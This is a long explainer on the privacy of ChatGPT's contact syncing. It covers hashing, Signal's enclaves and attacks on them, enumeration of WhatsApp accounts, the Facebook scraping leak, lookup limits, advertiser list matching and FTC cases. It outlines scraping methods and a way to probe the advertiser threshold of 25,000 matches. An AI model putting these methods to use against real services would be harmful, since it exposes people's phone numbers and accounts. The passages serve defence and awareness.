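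The download can be made smaller, but each method has a drawback. A service could send only the part of the list for one country or region, but it would then learn where Ana's contacts live, and someone with friends all over the world would need many parts. Another approach divides the job between two servers and keeps the contacts private as long as the servers' operators don't cooperate. Signal's developers considered that assumption unrealistic. In 2025, Gegenhuber and colleagues still described deploying private matching on WhatsApp's scale as "non-trivial".

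Private set intersection would also change how later alerts work. If OpenAI kept no code for Carla, Ana's phone would have to repeat the check from time to time to find out whether Carla had joined. Signal's app already did this when it used hashes. The alerts might arrive a little later, but OpenAI wouldn't need a permanent record of who has whose number. The method doesn't stop a user from filling an address book with guessed numbers, which is a separate weakness of contact matching.

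### Signal's use of secure hardware

Signal wanted the privacy of that approach without the download. In *Technology preview*, its developer moxie0 (2017) acknowledged that hashes of phone numbers "can almost always be inverted" and described a replacement that relies on special hardware.

The replacement uses an enclave, a sealed-off area on a server's processor. The processor encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory, so even the people who run the server can't read it. Before sending any contacts, the Signal app gets cryptographic proof that the enclave is running the exact program Signal published. It then encrypts the contacts so only the enclave can read them. The enclave checks the contacts for matches and sends back an encrypted result.

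This means users don't have to take Signal's word for what its server does with their contacts. Users have to trust a company that uses hashing on an ordinary server, because the company or an intruder could change the program to keep a copy of everything and nobody outside would notice.

Encrypting the memory was not enough, because the server's operator can still see which parts of it the program reads. In *Technology Deep Dive*, another post from Signal, gconnell (2022) gives the example of searching a sorted list. The program looks at the middle, then at the middle of one half, and so on until it reaches the number. Someone who knows the list and sees which positions the program reads can work out the number.

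Signal first solved this by reading through all its registered users for each batch of requests, so the pattern of reads was always the same. This was safe but slow. In 2022 Signal switched to Path ORAM, which moves each piece of data to a new random place every time the program reads it. In gconnell's simplified example with a billion users, a lookup takes about 1,800 memory operations instead of a billion. *EnigMap*, by Tinoco, Gao and Shi, reports that the 2017 design needed 500 servers and the 2022 design needed six. If those figures are right, cost is no longer a good reason for a large company to avoid this design.

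Security is a better reason to hesitate about enclaves. An enclave depends on Intel having built its chips correctly, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them. Hagen and colleagues pointed to the Foreshadow attack and noted that repairs often require new hardware. Private set intersection relies instead on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced an attack called WireTap. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and extracted the secret key that an Intel enclave uses to prove it is genuine. An attacker with that key could set up a fake enclave that passes the app's check. The device costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand parts, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Hacker News (2025) linked WireTap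 to Battering RAM, a similar attack from researchers in Leuven and Birmingham. WireTap needs physical access to the server, which rules out most thieves but not a data-centre employee or a government that can demand entry.

Signal's own program also had flaws. In 2026, CyberInsider reported that researchers at V12 had found two critical ones in the contact-matching enclave. Both occurred because operations could overlap when they shouldn't. A malicious server operator could have used the first to read the enclave's memory and the second to run code inside it. V12 built a working attack for each flaw on the same kind of hardware that Signal uses, and both attacks extracted the private key that protects users' requests. An operator with that key could have impersonated the enclave and read people's contacts. Signal has fixed both flaws.

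These failures are serious because the enclave is supposed to guard against a hostile operator, but they don't make Signal's design worse than ordinary hashing. To read contacts on Signal's server, an operator had to find an unknown flaw and write an attack. When a company hashes the numbers on its own server, the operator can read them by design. It also matters that outsiders could find the flaws. Signal publishes the enclave's code, so V12 could test it without asking for permission.

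Other companies now use secure hardware for larger jobs. WhatsApp, for example, uses AMD and Nvidia chips to run AI features such as message summaries without letting Meta read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an outside review that found 28 problems in that system, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have got around the privacy protections. Meta had capable engineers and the right hardware and still had these problems, so a company's statement that it uses secure hardware isn't enough to show that it protects people's data.

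A service can also avoid much of this difficulty by checking fewer people. According to Hagen and colleagues, Apple's iMessage waits until a user starts or continues a conversation with someone before checking whether that person uses the service. OpenAI could likewise check only Carla's number when Ana wants to invite her to something. Ana would lose the full list of friends and the later alerts, but the other 299 numbers would stay on her phone.

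### Questions to ask of any service

A company that has built contact matching well should be able to answer these questions in a page or two without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

- Does the company's server ever hold the phone numbers in readable form? If so, how long does it keep them, and do copies end up in logs or backups?
- Which hash function does it use, and how long does one calculation take? "We hash the numbers" could mean a tenth of a second of protection.
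- Is there a secret key? Who can use it, and would a thief who copied the database get the key too?
- Does the same number produce the same code for every uploader? If it does, the database also shows which users have contacts in common.
- Why does the company keep codes for people without accounts, and when does it delete them? Codes that it has deleted don't need any protection.
- Could the phone repeat the check later, so that the company doesn't have to store anything about those people?
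- Can outsiders confirm what the server does? Published code is useful, and it is more useful if the app refuses to send contacts to a server running anything else.
- Who outside the company has examined the system, and what did they find? A published list of problems and repairs is better evidence than a certificate, and a review that found nothing may not have looked very hard.

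## Checking whether strangers can find out who has an account

Contact matching shows users which phone numbers have accounts. The service can't reliably tell whether a number in an address book belongs to a friend, a stranger or nobody, so anyone who enters a number can find out whether it has an account. Better hashing doesn't prevent this, because the person asking already has the number and the system hashes it for them. Private set intersection doesn't prevent it either, because Ana still learns which of her numbers have accounts, and so would someone who filled an address book with guesses.

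A former partner or an employer can use contact syncing to check whether a number they already have is linked to an account. A scammer can submit millions of possible numbers to find the ones with accounts, a practice security researchers call enumeration. Limits on the number of lookups can stop enumeration, but they don't stop someone from checking a single number.

### Looking up one person

Suppose Ben's manager wants to know whether Ben uses ChatGPT. The manager saves Ben's number on a phone with no other contacts and turns on syncing. If OpenAI suggests an account, it is almost certainly Ben's. Ben probably won't find out unless the manager follows his account.

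The manager learns much less from a failed search, since Ben may have signed up with only an email address. But because OpenAI keeps checking for matches, Carla's former partner could save her number, sync once and learn months later that she had joined.

Someone who has a number from a missed call or an anonymous advert might also learn whose it is, if OpenAI shows a name or photo with the suggestion. In its May 2026 US policy, OpenAI says some of its services let users add a profile picture and username, but it hasn't said what a suggestion contains.

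People already use phone numbers to find out who has an account on other services. In 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that senior US officials' phone numbers led to their accounts on WhatsApp and other messengers. According to Gegenhuber and colleagues, two of them, Pete Hegseth and Mike Waltz, had public profile pictures that clearly showed their faces, which made it easy to confirm that the numbers were theirs.

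### How researchers enumerated WhatsApp

In 2012 researchers checked 10 million US numbers on WhatsApp in under two and a half hours and found 21,095 accounts. Hagen and colleagues later checked 50.5 million numbers, about a tenth of all US mobile numbers by their count, and found 5 million accounts in 34 days. Both teams worked through the official app, which limited what they could do.

Gegenhuber and colleagues, most of them at the University of Vienna, used an unofficial program instead. Volunteers had written it by working out how WhatsApp's web version exchanges data with the company's servers. It let the researchers put 50,000 phone numbers in a single request. They ran it from one university server with five logged-in sessions and made no effort to disguise their activity.

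The researchers expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, so they started with the 32 million US numbers in a file leaked from Facebook. Checking those took less than an hour, and checking the whole file of 488 million numbers took less than a day. After a week WhatsApp still hadn't reacted, and they decided to try all 63.17 billion plausible mobile numbers in the world.

Each session could check about 7,000 numbers a second, which is fast enough to get through the full list in three weeks:

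- 7,000 numbers per second × 5 sessions × 3,600 seconds = 126 million numbers an hour
- 63.17 billion ÷ 126 million per hour ≈ 501 hours, or about 21 days

The researchers spread the work over four months, from mid-December 2024 to mid-April 2025, because they collected other details in separate rounds and checked four countries repeatedly. WhatsApp never stopped them, apart from one temporary ban that they blamed on their own mistake.

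They found 3.46 billion accounts in the first round, about one for every 18 numbers they tried, and the repeat checks raised the total to 3.55 billion. WhatsApp's public figure was "more than 2 billion people", though one person can have several accounts. More than 90% of the accounts had refreshed their encryption keys within the past month, so most were in use.

A list of working numbers is useful to scammers by itself, but the researchers could also see details about the accounts. About 57% had a public profile picture, and at least 29% had a readable "about" text, a short line that users write about themselves. Some people had used it to state their politics, religion or sexual orientation, or to give a government or military work email address. The researchers could also see how many extra devices, such as laptops, each account used, and could tell Android phones from iPhones by how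 the phones numbered their encryption keys. They couldn't read messages, which WhatsApp encrypts end to end.

To test whether someone could collect the pictures in bulk, they downloaded 77 million in a few hours, all from accounts with numbers beginning +1, the US country code. Software detected a face in about two-thirds of a random sample of 500,000. A criminal could use a collection like that to build a reverse phone book that finds a stranger's phone number from a photo.

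In some countries, just having an account can be dangerous. The researchers found 2.3 million WhatsApp accounts with numbers from China, 1.6 million from Myanmar and five from North Korea, all countries that had banned the app. They found nearly 60 million from Iran, two days before the government lifted its ban.

The researchers hadn't asked any of these people for permission. They argued that only a real test could show whether the attack would work. As precautions, they increased the load gradually, gave a contact address for complaints, avoided analysing individual users and deleted the data before publishing. None of their requests reached anyone's phone. Their argument is convincing for the count, especially as Meta, WhatsApp's owner, hadn't acted on an earlier warning about weak limits. It is weaker for the 77 million photos, because they could probably have shown the same thing by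 downloading far fewer.

### How WhatsApp fixed the problem

Meta took just over a year to fix the fault. The researchers first reported weak limits on 5 September 2024, before they had tried enumeration. In March 2025 they warned Meta explicitly about enumeration, and Meta marked the report as a duplicate. In April they wrote that they had done it on a large scale, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". They reopened it, and in August they sent Meta a draft of the paper with a publication date. Eight days later Meta asked them to postpone publication and invited them to a call. Meta cooperated from then on, and the researchers helped confirm that the new protections were working by early October.

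The most important fix was counting how many different accounts each user has looked up since joining. With an ordinary limit on lookup speed, it is hard to distinguish a busy user from a scraper (someone who collects data with automated tools), because an app may check the same 300 friends repeatedly. If only new numbers are counted, Ana's total is still about 300 after a month of daily checks, while a scraper's could be in the millions.

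WhatsApp estimates how many different numbers a user has looked up without keeping a list of them. One well-known method of this kind hashes each number into a string of ones and zeros and stores only the length of the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. After a thousand different numbers, the longest run is typically about ten zeros, and checking the same number again never makes it longer.

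WhatsApp also feeds the estimates into software that looks for scrapers, and limits how many profile pictures and "about" texts one user can see, even those visible to everyone. In its response, WhatsApp wrote that the researchers had "exceeded our intended limits" and that it had already been working on some of the new defences.

### The Facebook leak

In April 2021 Business Insider reported that an unsecured database with details of more than 530 million Facebook users was publicly available. According to the company's explanation in *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data* (Clark, 2021), scrapers had collected the details before September 2019 through Facebook's contact importer, using software that imitated the Facebook app and uploaded large sets of phone numbers. Fortune (2021) quoted the security researcher Mikko Hypponen, who said the attackers made "an address book with every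 phone number on the planet" and asked Facebook which of those contacts had accounts.

Clark described the usual method in another post, *Scraping by the Numbers* (2021). Scrapers choose a densely populated area, generate phone numbers in the local format and divide them among the address books of many simulated phones. Each phone uploads only its share, so it stays under the service's limits and looks like an ordinary user's. The scrapers then combine the results in one database.

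Because the importer led to people's profiles, the scrapers got more than phone numbers. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that almost every entry also had a name, gender and Facebook ID. Most had at least one other detail, such as an employer, birthday, email address or relationship status.

In November 2022 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2022), fined Meta's Irish company €265 million under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even though Facebook had stressed that nobody had hacked its systems. The company had broken two rules, which required it to design its products to protect personal data and to set protective defaults. According to the German privacy site datenschutz notizen, the regulator's order applied to features that by default let "Everyone" search for a user. Meta had to make sure that people's data wasn't open to an unlimited number of others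 unless they had chosen this.

Facebook changed the importer in 2019, but it couldn't get the data back. About six years after the scraping, Gegenhuber and colleagues found that 281 million of the 488 million valid numbers in the leak, or 58%, had active WhatsApp accounts. They write "nearly half" in the paper's summary, but their detailed count is higher. The share of entries that still describe the right person will differ somewhat, because some numbers will have passed to new owners and some people keep a number without using WhatsApp. Even so, the count shows that a list of phone numbers stays useful to criminals for years.

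### What a limit on lookups can do

Suppose OpenAI let each account check 5,000 numbers a day. That would be plenty for Ana, who has 300 contacts. There are 2.87 billion possible US mobile numbers, so a scraper with one account would need 574,000 days, or more than 1,500 years, to check them all. But scrapers can open many accounts, and they may not want every number.

| Numbers to check | Account-days | With 100 accounts | With 10,000 accounts |
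|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million in one region | 2,000 | 20 days | Within a day |
| 32 million US numbers from the Facebook leak | 6,400 | 64 days | Within a day |
| All 2.87 billion in the US | 574,000 | 16 years | 57 days |
| All 63.17 billion worldwide | 12.6 million | 346 years | 3.5 years |

The Facebook leak is a particularly good starting point for a scraper because it removes most of the guessing and already includes names to match to the results.

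A lifetime cap like WhatsApp's is much stronger. If each account could only ever check 5,000 different numbers, 100 accounts could check 500,000 in total. Covering the US would take 574,000 accounts. Few honest users would notice the cap, though the company would need to make exceptions for people with very large address books.

How well both caps work depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. An OpenAI account generally needs only an email address, which costs a scraper almost nothing. OpenAI could require a verified phone number before anyone can sync. It doesn't accept landlines or internet-based numbers for verification, and each number can be used for at most three accounts. A scraper would therefore need at least 3,334 mobile numbers to open 10,000 accounts. A determined criminal could get them, but the attack would cost more.

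A company can also look for odd behaviour, such as someone uploading an address book with 5,000 consecutive phone numbers or a contact in every town of a foreign country. Clark wrote in 2021 that Facebook had more than 100 people working on scraping and similar misuse, and that it blocked billions of suspected scraping actions a day. None of this would help Ben, because his manager needs only one lookup and would seem like any other new user.

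### Protecting people from a single lookup

The social network Bluesky (2025) introduced a contact finder in December 2025 that matches two people only if both have turned it on and each has the other's number. Users must first prove that they own their number. Under the matching rule, Ben's manager would learn nothing unless Ben had turned on the feature and saved the manager's number. Enumeration also becomes nearly pointless, because a scraper who uploaded every US number would find only people who had saved the scraper's own number.

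The protection has gaps because Ben may well have his manager's number, and many people never delete a former partner's. The rule also makes the feature less useful, since Ana can't find Ben until he turns the feature on too. Bluesky warned early users that matches might take time to appear.

The mutual rule also lets Bluesky store codes for pairs of phone numbers instead of single numbers. US numbers form about 8 billion billion possible pairs. One graphics card would need about nine years to try them all at the SHA-256 speed used earlier, compared with a tenth of a second for single numbers. But someone who already knew Ana's number would need only a tenth of a second to find her US contacts, so it matters that Bluesky also protects the codes with a hardware key that it stores separately from the database.

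A setting that lets people choose not to be found is simpler. X's *About your email and phone number discoverability privacy settings* explains how users of the social network can stop others from finding them by phone number or email address. Discord's *What is Find Your Friends?* describes a stricter version for its chat app, which matches two people only if both have agreed to be discoverable and lets either turn this off later.

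Such a setting stops both the manager and the scraper, but only for people who have it set to private. Many users never look at their privacy settings, so the default is very important. After the Facebook leak, Clark suggested that people check who could find and contact them on Facebook, but this didn't help anyone whose details were already in the file.

### What OpenAI offers ChatGPT users

OpenAI has not announced any of these protections for contact syncing. On its help pages, it doesn't mention a limit on how many numbers a user can check, a rule that both people must have each other's number, or a way to stay out of suggestions. Its US policy from May 2026 and its European policy from June both list users' data controls, such as deleting chats and clearing browsing history, but neither lists a setting that stops others from finding a user's account.

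The missing setting is more worrying than the missing limit. OpenAI may well have a limit and keep it secret, because scrapers who knew it could stay just below it. A privacy setting is useful only if people know about it, so OpenAI would have no such reason to hide one.

Users can't change the phone numbers on their accounts. They also can't currently remove them, according to *1-800-ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page about phoning the chatbot.

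This is hardest on people who gave a number only because OpenAI once required it at sign-up. Some of those numbers are now out of date. In the OpenAI forum post *Codex Desktop still requires verification of inaccessible old phone number*, a user complained that Codex kept asking them to verify a number they had added in 2023 and no longer had. If Ben is in the same position and wants to remove his number, the only way OpenAI describes is to delete his account.

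No coverage of contact syncing mentions anyone using it to find ChatGPT accounts in bulk, and if OpenAI hasn't released the feature, there may be nothing to attack yet. After a launch, a lack of reports wouldn't be very reassuring. Gegenhuber and colleagues checked billions of numbers on WhatsApp without the company stopping them, and the Facebook database made headlines more than 18 months after the scraping.

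### How sensitive it is to have a ChatGPT account

For most people, having a ChatGPT account reveals about as much as having an email address. A match doesn't show what Ben asks, how often he uses ChatGPT or whether he has opened it since 2023. It reveals much less than a match with a service like BetterHelp, where being a customer suggests that someone wanted counselling.

Some people have a reason to keep their account private. Ben's employer may have forbidden ChatGPT, or he may be a translator who promised his clients he works without it. Having an account doesn't prove that he broke a rule or a promise, but a suspicious manager might think it does. The risk could be more serious in a country that punishes people for using foreign online services, as it is for some WhatsApp users. Someone with a pseudonymous account also has more to lose if a suggestion connects the pseudonym with their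 phone number.

The main danger of enumeration is fraud. A scammer with a list of ChatGPT users' numbers could text all of them about a failed subscription payment. Scammers can already send that message to random numbers, but many recipients won't have an account and will ignore it. With the list, every message would go to a number with an account, and the scammer could address each person by name if the suggestions had included names.

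The harm therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI shows with a match. It could hide the name and photo on Ben's account until he agrees to connect, and let Ana's phone label the suggestion with the name she saved for him. Ana would still recognise Ben, but a scraper who guessed his number would learn only that it had an account.

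## Checking whether phone numbers serve other purposes

A phone number that helps Ana find Ben can also help an advertiser reach him. OpenAI started showing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, and it now lets advertisers upload lists of phone numbers to show ads to people whose accounts match. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI compares those lists only with the details on users' own accounts, and no public source shows it using synced contacts for ads.

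Anyone can partly check whether a company uses phone numbers for other purposes by reading its privacy policy, which should explain what it does with each kind of data. Comparing dated versions of the policy for the same region shows when the stated uses changed. But a policy shows only what the company permits itself to do. Finding out what it actually does takes an experiment, such as giving it a new phone number for one purpose and watching whether the number turns up anywhere else.

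### What the current policies allow

The table in OpenAI's European policy of August 2026 still lists Contact Data from address books for only one purpose, finding contacts. For personalised ads, which need the user's consent, it lists account information, content such as prompts and files, usage data and device information.

Ben's phone number counts as account information. If he consents, OpenAI can use the copy on his account to personalise ads. The table doesn't cover the copy that came from Ana's phone. Carla has no account, so the only copy of Carla's number involved is the one from Ana's phone.

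OpenAI's current US policy, dated 10 September, still doesn't make this distinction. It lists finding contacts as a separate purpose. Read generously, that means the contacts are used only for that purpose, but OpenAI could also argue that the wording covers ads. OpenAI could remove the doubt by giving US users the European table.

OpenAI also uses phone numbers to advertise its own products. OpenAI says on its marketing help page that it may send a hashed version of a user's phone number or email address to social networks and advertising platforms. These companies match the hash to their own accounts and can then show that person an ad for, say, ChatGPT Pro. As in the BetterHelp case, the hash doesn't hide Ben from a company that already has his number. US users can opt out under Marketing Privacy in their data controls. OpenAI describes sharing users' own details and doesn't mention numbers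 from their address books.

### How the policies changed after February

In the US, the biggest change came on 30 April. Until then, OpenAI stated in its policy that it didn't engage in "targeted advertising", according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The new text allowed it to share limited personal data with marketing partners and promote its products on other companies' sites. OpenAI also turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, according to *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*.

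OpenAI's policy of 9 February, as quoted by Wigington Intelligence, already included a line about receiving purchase data from advertisers. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, later described the April policy as the first to state this explicitly.

The later US changes were smaller. In May, OpenAI wrote that it "may receive" information from advertisers and other data partners, and by September it had changed this to "We receive". The September policy says that OpenAI uses this information to improve its services in general, whereas the May version mentioned only ads. The September policy also adds "ads history and interests" to the data OpenAI collects about people on the Free and Go plans.

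The European policy of 4 June listed no advertising purposes in its table. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI emailed European users on 15 August to tell them ads would begin later that month. The policy of 24 August added personalised ads, generic ads and reports to advertisers. Both versions list Contact Data only under finding contacts. OpenAI added the advertising rows to the same table, so it probably left Contact Data out of them deliberately.

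Comparing the policy texts directly helps to avoid false alarms. In June, ConductAtlas reported in an analysis that OpenAI had "quietly dropped" its advertiser data partnerships, then wrote in its change log that the policy explicitly covered them again. The US policy of 18 May mentioned data from advertisers and the European policy of 4 June didn't, so ConductAtlas's automated system had probably mixed up regional versions.

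### How advertisers reach people by phone number

Advertisers can upload customer lists containing email addresses and phone numbers, either raw or hashed, or the advertising IDs of Android phones. OpenAI then checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users. PPC Land reported that observers first spotted the upload tool in mid-May 2026 and that it appeared in more advertisers' accounts in early July. In October, the technology site 404 Media investigated ChatGPT's advertising system and ran two ads of its own. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that an advertiser could be a big business or "essentially a random person".

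Suppose a shoe shop has the phone numbers of 60,000 customers, including Ben and Carla. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the process works roughly like this:

1. The shop uploads the numbers with their country codes. It can hash them with SHA-256 first.
2. OpenAI compares the list with its accounts, which usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. Say it finds 30,000 matches, including Ben.
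3. The shop chooses whether to show an ad only to those 30,000 people or to hide it from them. It can also leave the ad open to everyone and raise or lower its bid for people on the list, by up to ten times in either direction.
4. When Ben next uses ChatGPT on the Free or Go plan, his place on the list helps determine whether he sees the ad.
5. OpenAI deletes the uploaded file, usually within 24 hours.

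An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target ads at a list or change its bids for the people on it. Cox gives the threshold as more than 25,000 entries, but OpenAI's page gives it as matches. The shop's 60,000 numbers would not be enough if only 20,000 belonged to ChatGPT users. With fewer than 25,000 matches, the shop could only hide an ad from the people on its list. Under the July version of the page, it couldn't do that either.

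OpenAI told 404 Media that being on an advertiser's list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. It added, in a part of the reply quoted by Bot Mutiny, that advertisers "cannot see which individuals matched or select specific people within an audience." When Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the raw lists it receives, the company didn't answer directly and repeated that advertisers can upload raw or hashed lists.

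The reply eases the worry that someone could single Ben out, but he can still get ads because a shop he once bought from gave OpenAI his number. Cox calls the practice "somewhat standard" in advertising and argues that ChatGPT's users may not know about it. A setting lets users stop ChatGPT from using past chats, activity and preferences to choose ads. The wording Bot Mutiny quotes doesn't mention advertisers' lists, so Ben couldn't tell from it whether switching the setting off would remove him from the shop's audience.

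According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, OpenAI's advertising terms require advertisers to use their own customer data, not lists from data brokers. The rule is sensible, but a broker's list of phone numbers looks much like a shop's. The issue is less pressing in Europe for now, because OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom lists in campaigns aimed at the European Economic Area or Switzerland while personalised ads are unavailable there.

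### How advertiser matching compares with contact syncing

OpenAI looks for the numbers among its accounts whether they come from Ana or the shoe shop, and Ben doesn't have to agree to the upload. The main differences are who supplies the numbers and what happens after a match.

| | Contact syncing | Advertiser matching |
|---|---|---|
| Who uploads | A user, from an address book | An advertiser, from a customer list |
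| What OpenAI compares | Phone numbers | Phone numbers, email addresses or Android advertising IDs |
| Who learns of a match | The uploader, for each person | The advertiser learns about the group, not each person |
| What the matched person may notice | A notification if the uploader follows them | An ad |
| What OpenAI keeps | Codes, including those of non-users, with no stated time limit | A record of the audience, but usually not the file after 24 hours |

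The last entry is partly an inference. OpenAI doesn't describe the record it keeps, but it must store which accounts matched, or the shop couldn't use the audience the following week. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it keeps anything about people like Carla, who are on the list but have no account.

OpenAI learns from Ana's address book that she has Ben's number, and from the shop's list that he is probably a customer. Most people won't mind OpenAI knowing where they buy shoes, but a list from a debt adviser or a clinic would reveal much more.

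Hiding individual matches protects Ben better than contact syncing does, but a dishonest advertiser may be able to get around it by building a list with exactly 24,999 matches, adding Ben's number and checking whether the tool still labels the list "Exclusion only". This would work only if OpenAI applies the limit exactly and updates the label immediately. OpenAI could prevent this by making the limit slightly inexact, and may already do so.

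The advertising tool lets advertisers upload SHA-256 hashes made without a secret key, so OpenAI must be able to produce the same hashes for the numbers on its accounts. That doesn't show which method it uses for contact syncing. If it used the same one, an employee with access to both systems could compare the shop's list directly with the hashes from Ana's address book and find Carla on both.

A keyed hash with a key reserved for contact syncing would make that much harder. Carla's number would have one code in the advertising system and a different one among Ana's contacts, and nobody could connect them without using the key. OpenAI would then have a technical barrier between the two uses as well as a promise in a policy.

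### The Facebook and Twitter cases

Facebook and Twitter have both used phone numbers for advertising after asking for them for another reason. In *Investigating Sources of PII Used in Facebook's Targeted Advertising* (2019), Venkatadri and colleagues describe adding a new phone number to a Facebook account as a security measure. They used Facebook's advertising tools to test the number and found that, within weeks, an advertiser could reach the account through it.

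They got the same result with a number that Facebook had only from someone else's synced contacts. This is the closest precedent for the worry about OpenAI, but Facebook also collected names and other details from address books, which could help it work out whose number it had. OpenAI says it takes only numbers. If Ben's account had only an email address, OpenAI couldn't tell from the number alone that an entry in Ana's phone was his.

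In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of asking for phone numbers for security without disclosing that it also used them for ads. The accusation was part of a much larger case, which Facebook settled for $5 billion. The order required a company-wide privacy programme, outside assessments and an independent privacy committee on the board. It also banned Facebook from targeting ads with phone numbers it had collected for security features, or sharing them for that purpose. Facebook could still use the same number if it had obtained it separately and legitimately, and the ban didn't cover numbers from other people's address books.

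The Twitter case of May 2022 is closer to what OpenAI offers advertisers. According to the FTC, more than 140 million people gave Twitter a phone number or email address between 2013 and 2019 after Twitter told them it was for account security. Twitter then compared these details with advertisers' lists so the advertisers could reach them. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty, and the order banned it from profiting from the deceptively collected data. It also had to tell users what it had done, offer them secure ways to log in without a phone number, and run a privacy and security programme with independent assessments.

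Both companies got into trouble over what they had told people when asking for their phone numbers. Matching customer lists is legal in the US, and OpenAI describes it openly to advertisers. But OpenAI hasn't said whether advertisers' lists also match numbers that people gave only to verify an account or get an API key. If it told those people that the number was just for security and then used it for ads, it would be doing what Twitter did. People may find it useful to take a screenshot of the explanation OpenAI shows when it asks for their number.

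### Signs of a change

If OpenAI changes how it uses synced contacts, the change will probably look similar to those it made in the US on 30 April. It added a new purpose, promoting itself on other sites, and a new category of recipient, marketing partners. It also turned on marketing cookies by default for free users. None of these changes were about synced contacts.

In Europe, a new purpose should be easy to spot, because Contact Data would have to appear in another row of the table, such as the one for personalised ads. In the US, OpenAI might not think it needed to change the policy. The App Store listing could be more informative there, since Apple makes developers declare why they collect each kind of data. If "Contacts" appeared under advertising, that would be a clear sign of a new purpose, even if the policy stayed the same.

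The policy's section on disclosure or the help page about OpenAI's marketing could name a new recipient. Readers can check both for any mention of sharing address-book numbers, even hashed ones, with advertisers or marketing partners.

OpenAI might add a setting, switched on by default, that allows it to use contacts for ads. The phone's permission prompt would still protect people who had never let the app read their address book, but not those who had already synced, because OpenAI could apply the new setting to the codes it had kept.

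## Deciding whether to sync, and how to undo it

As of December 2026, a user who synced their contacts would give OpenAI a lasting record of whose numbers they have and get very little in return. The possible benefits are recommended accounts to follow, alerts when a contact joins later and, as PCMag suggested, easier invitations to group chats. OpenAI has since closed group chats to new members, and it hasn't explained what following someone in ChatGPT does. The alerts would still show that a friend has an account, but the user could just ask the friend.

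### What group chats offered

OpenAI began testing group chats on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later it said it would open them to all logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), a user started a group chat by tapping an icon in any conversation and sending a link to between one and twenty people. Anyone in the group could pass the link on. If the conversation already had messages in it, the group got a copy, so the original stayed private.

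People joining their first group could set up a short profile with a name, username and photo. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to join in only when a reply seemed useful, and members could call on it by name. Each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person it answered. ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory (the details it keeps about a user from earlier conversations) or form new memories from the group.

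None of this needed contact syncing, because someone planning a trip with eight friends could paste the link into a WhatsApp group they already had. Syncing might have shown which friends had accounts, but each friend still had to accept the invitation, and anyone without an account had to open one.

OpenAI began phasing out group chats in July, and even old invitation links no longer work for newcomers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. A user who syncs today therefore can't invite anyone to a group chat, even one they already belong to. Existing members in the UK can only read their old groups, while those elsewhere can keep writing as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on.

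OpenAI gives simplicity as its reason for closing group chats and says it is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. A replacement for group chats could make syncing useful again.

### What following someone does

OpenAI doesn't say what following someone does beyond the notification and the option to follow back. In November 2026, its list of well over a hundred ChatGPT help articles had none on following people.

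Following other users did have a clear purpose in Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI works on user profiles and direct messaging for ChatGPT* (2025) describes how Sora users could set up profiles, follow one another and watch videos in a personalised feed. Contact syncing would have made sense there, because new users could find friends and then see what they posted.

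OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It last updated its help page on syncing the next day and may have removed a mention of Sora, which would explain why the page mentions following at all. This is a guess based on two dates, but a copy of the page from February would show whether it used to mention Sora.

The closest thing in ChatGPT now is the shareable profile, which OpenAI introduced in September. It shows a user's bio, their activity and any Sites (small websites made with ChatGPT) they choose to include. Only people signed in to ChatGPT can open the link, even if the profile is public. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention followers or phone contacts.

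A personal ChatGPT Site normally gets a random identifier in its web address, but the address may include the owner's username once their profile is public, according to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*. Someone who uses their real name as a username might not want it there.

### Whether OpenAI is building a social network

On 15 April 2025, The Verge and CNBC reported that OpenAI was in the early stages of building a social network. CNBC's source, in a story carried by NBC DFW, said the network would compete with X and Instagram. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls launching a social network* (2025), OpenAI was thought to have an internal prototype built around ChatGPT's image generator, but might still drop the idea. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI hadn't announced anything.

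OpenAI did release several social features over the following months. The Sora app, released that autumn, was the closest to what the reports had described. In October Tibor Blaho, who often shares details of unreleased AI products, found signs of direct messaging in a test version of ChatGPT's Android app. BGR's *ChatGPT Leak Hints User-To-User DMs Are Coming Soon* (2025) reported that the feature was codenamed "Calpico Rooms" and would let people invite others, block them and get a notification when someone joined or left. Group chats came out a month later and were similar enough that they may well have been the same project.

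PCMag's February 2026 report, excerpted on Slashdot, suggested that contact syncing "might be the first step toward a much bigger evolution" for ChatGPT. That was reasonable to infer at the time, since users of a social network need a way to find each other. OpenAI hasn't said that syncing is a step towards a social network. Its group chat announcement described a more modest goal, for ChatGPT to become "a shared space to collaborate and interact with others".

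The inference looks weaker now. AP (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI was shutting down Sora, which AP called the company's "social media app". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained that the app used a lot of computing power when OpenAI was short of it, and that the company was prioritizing business products over experiments. OpenAI started retiring group chats less than four months later.

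Most of the sharing features it has added since then are for people who work together, such as documents and slides that several people can edit. Phone numbers aren't much use for these features. For example, the owner of a Site shares it with someone outside their workspace by entering that person's email address.

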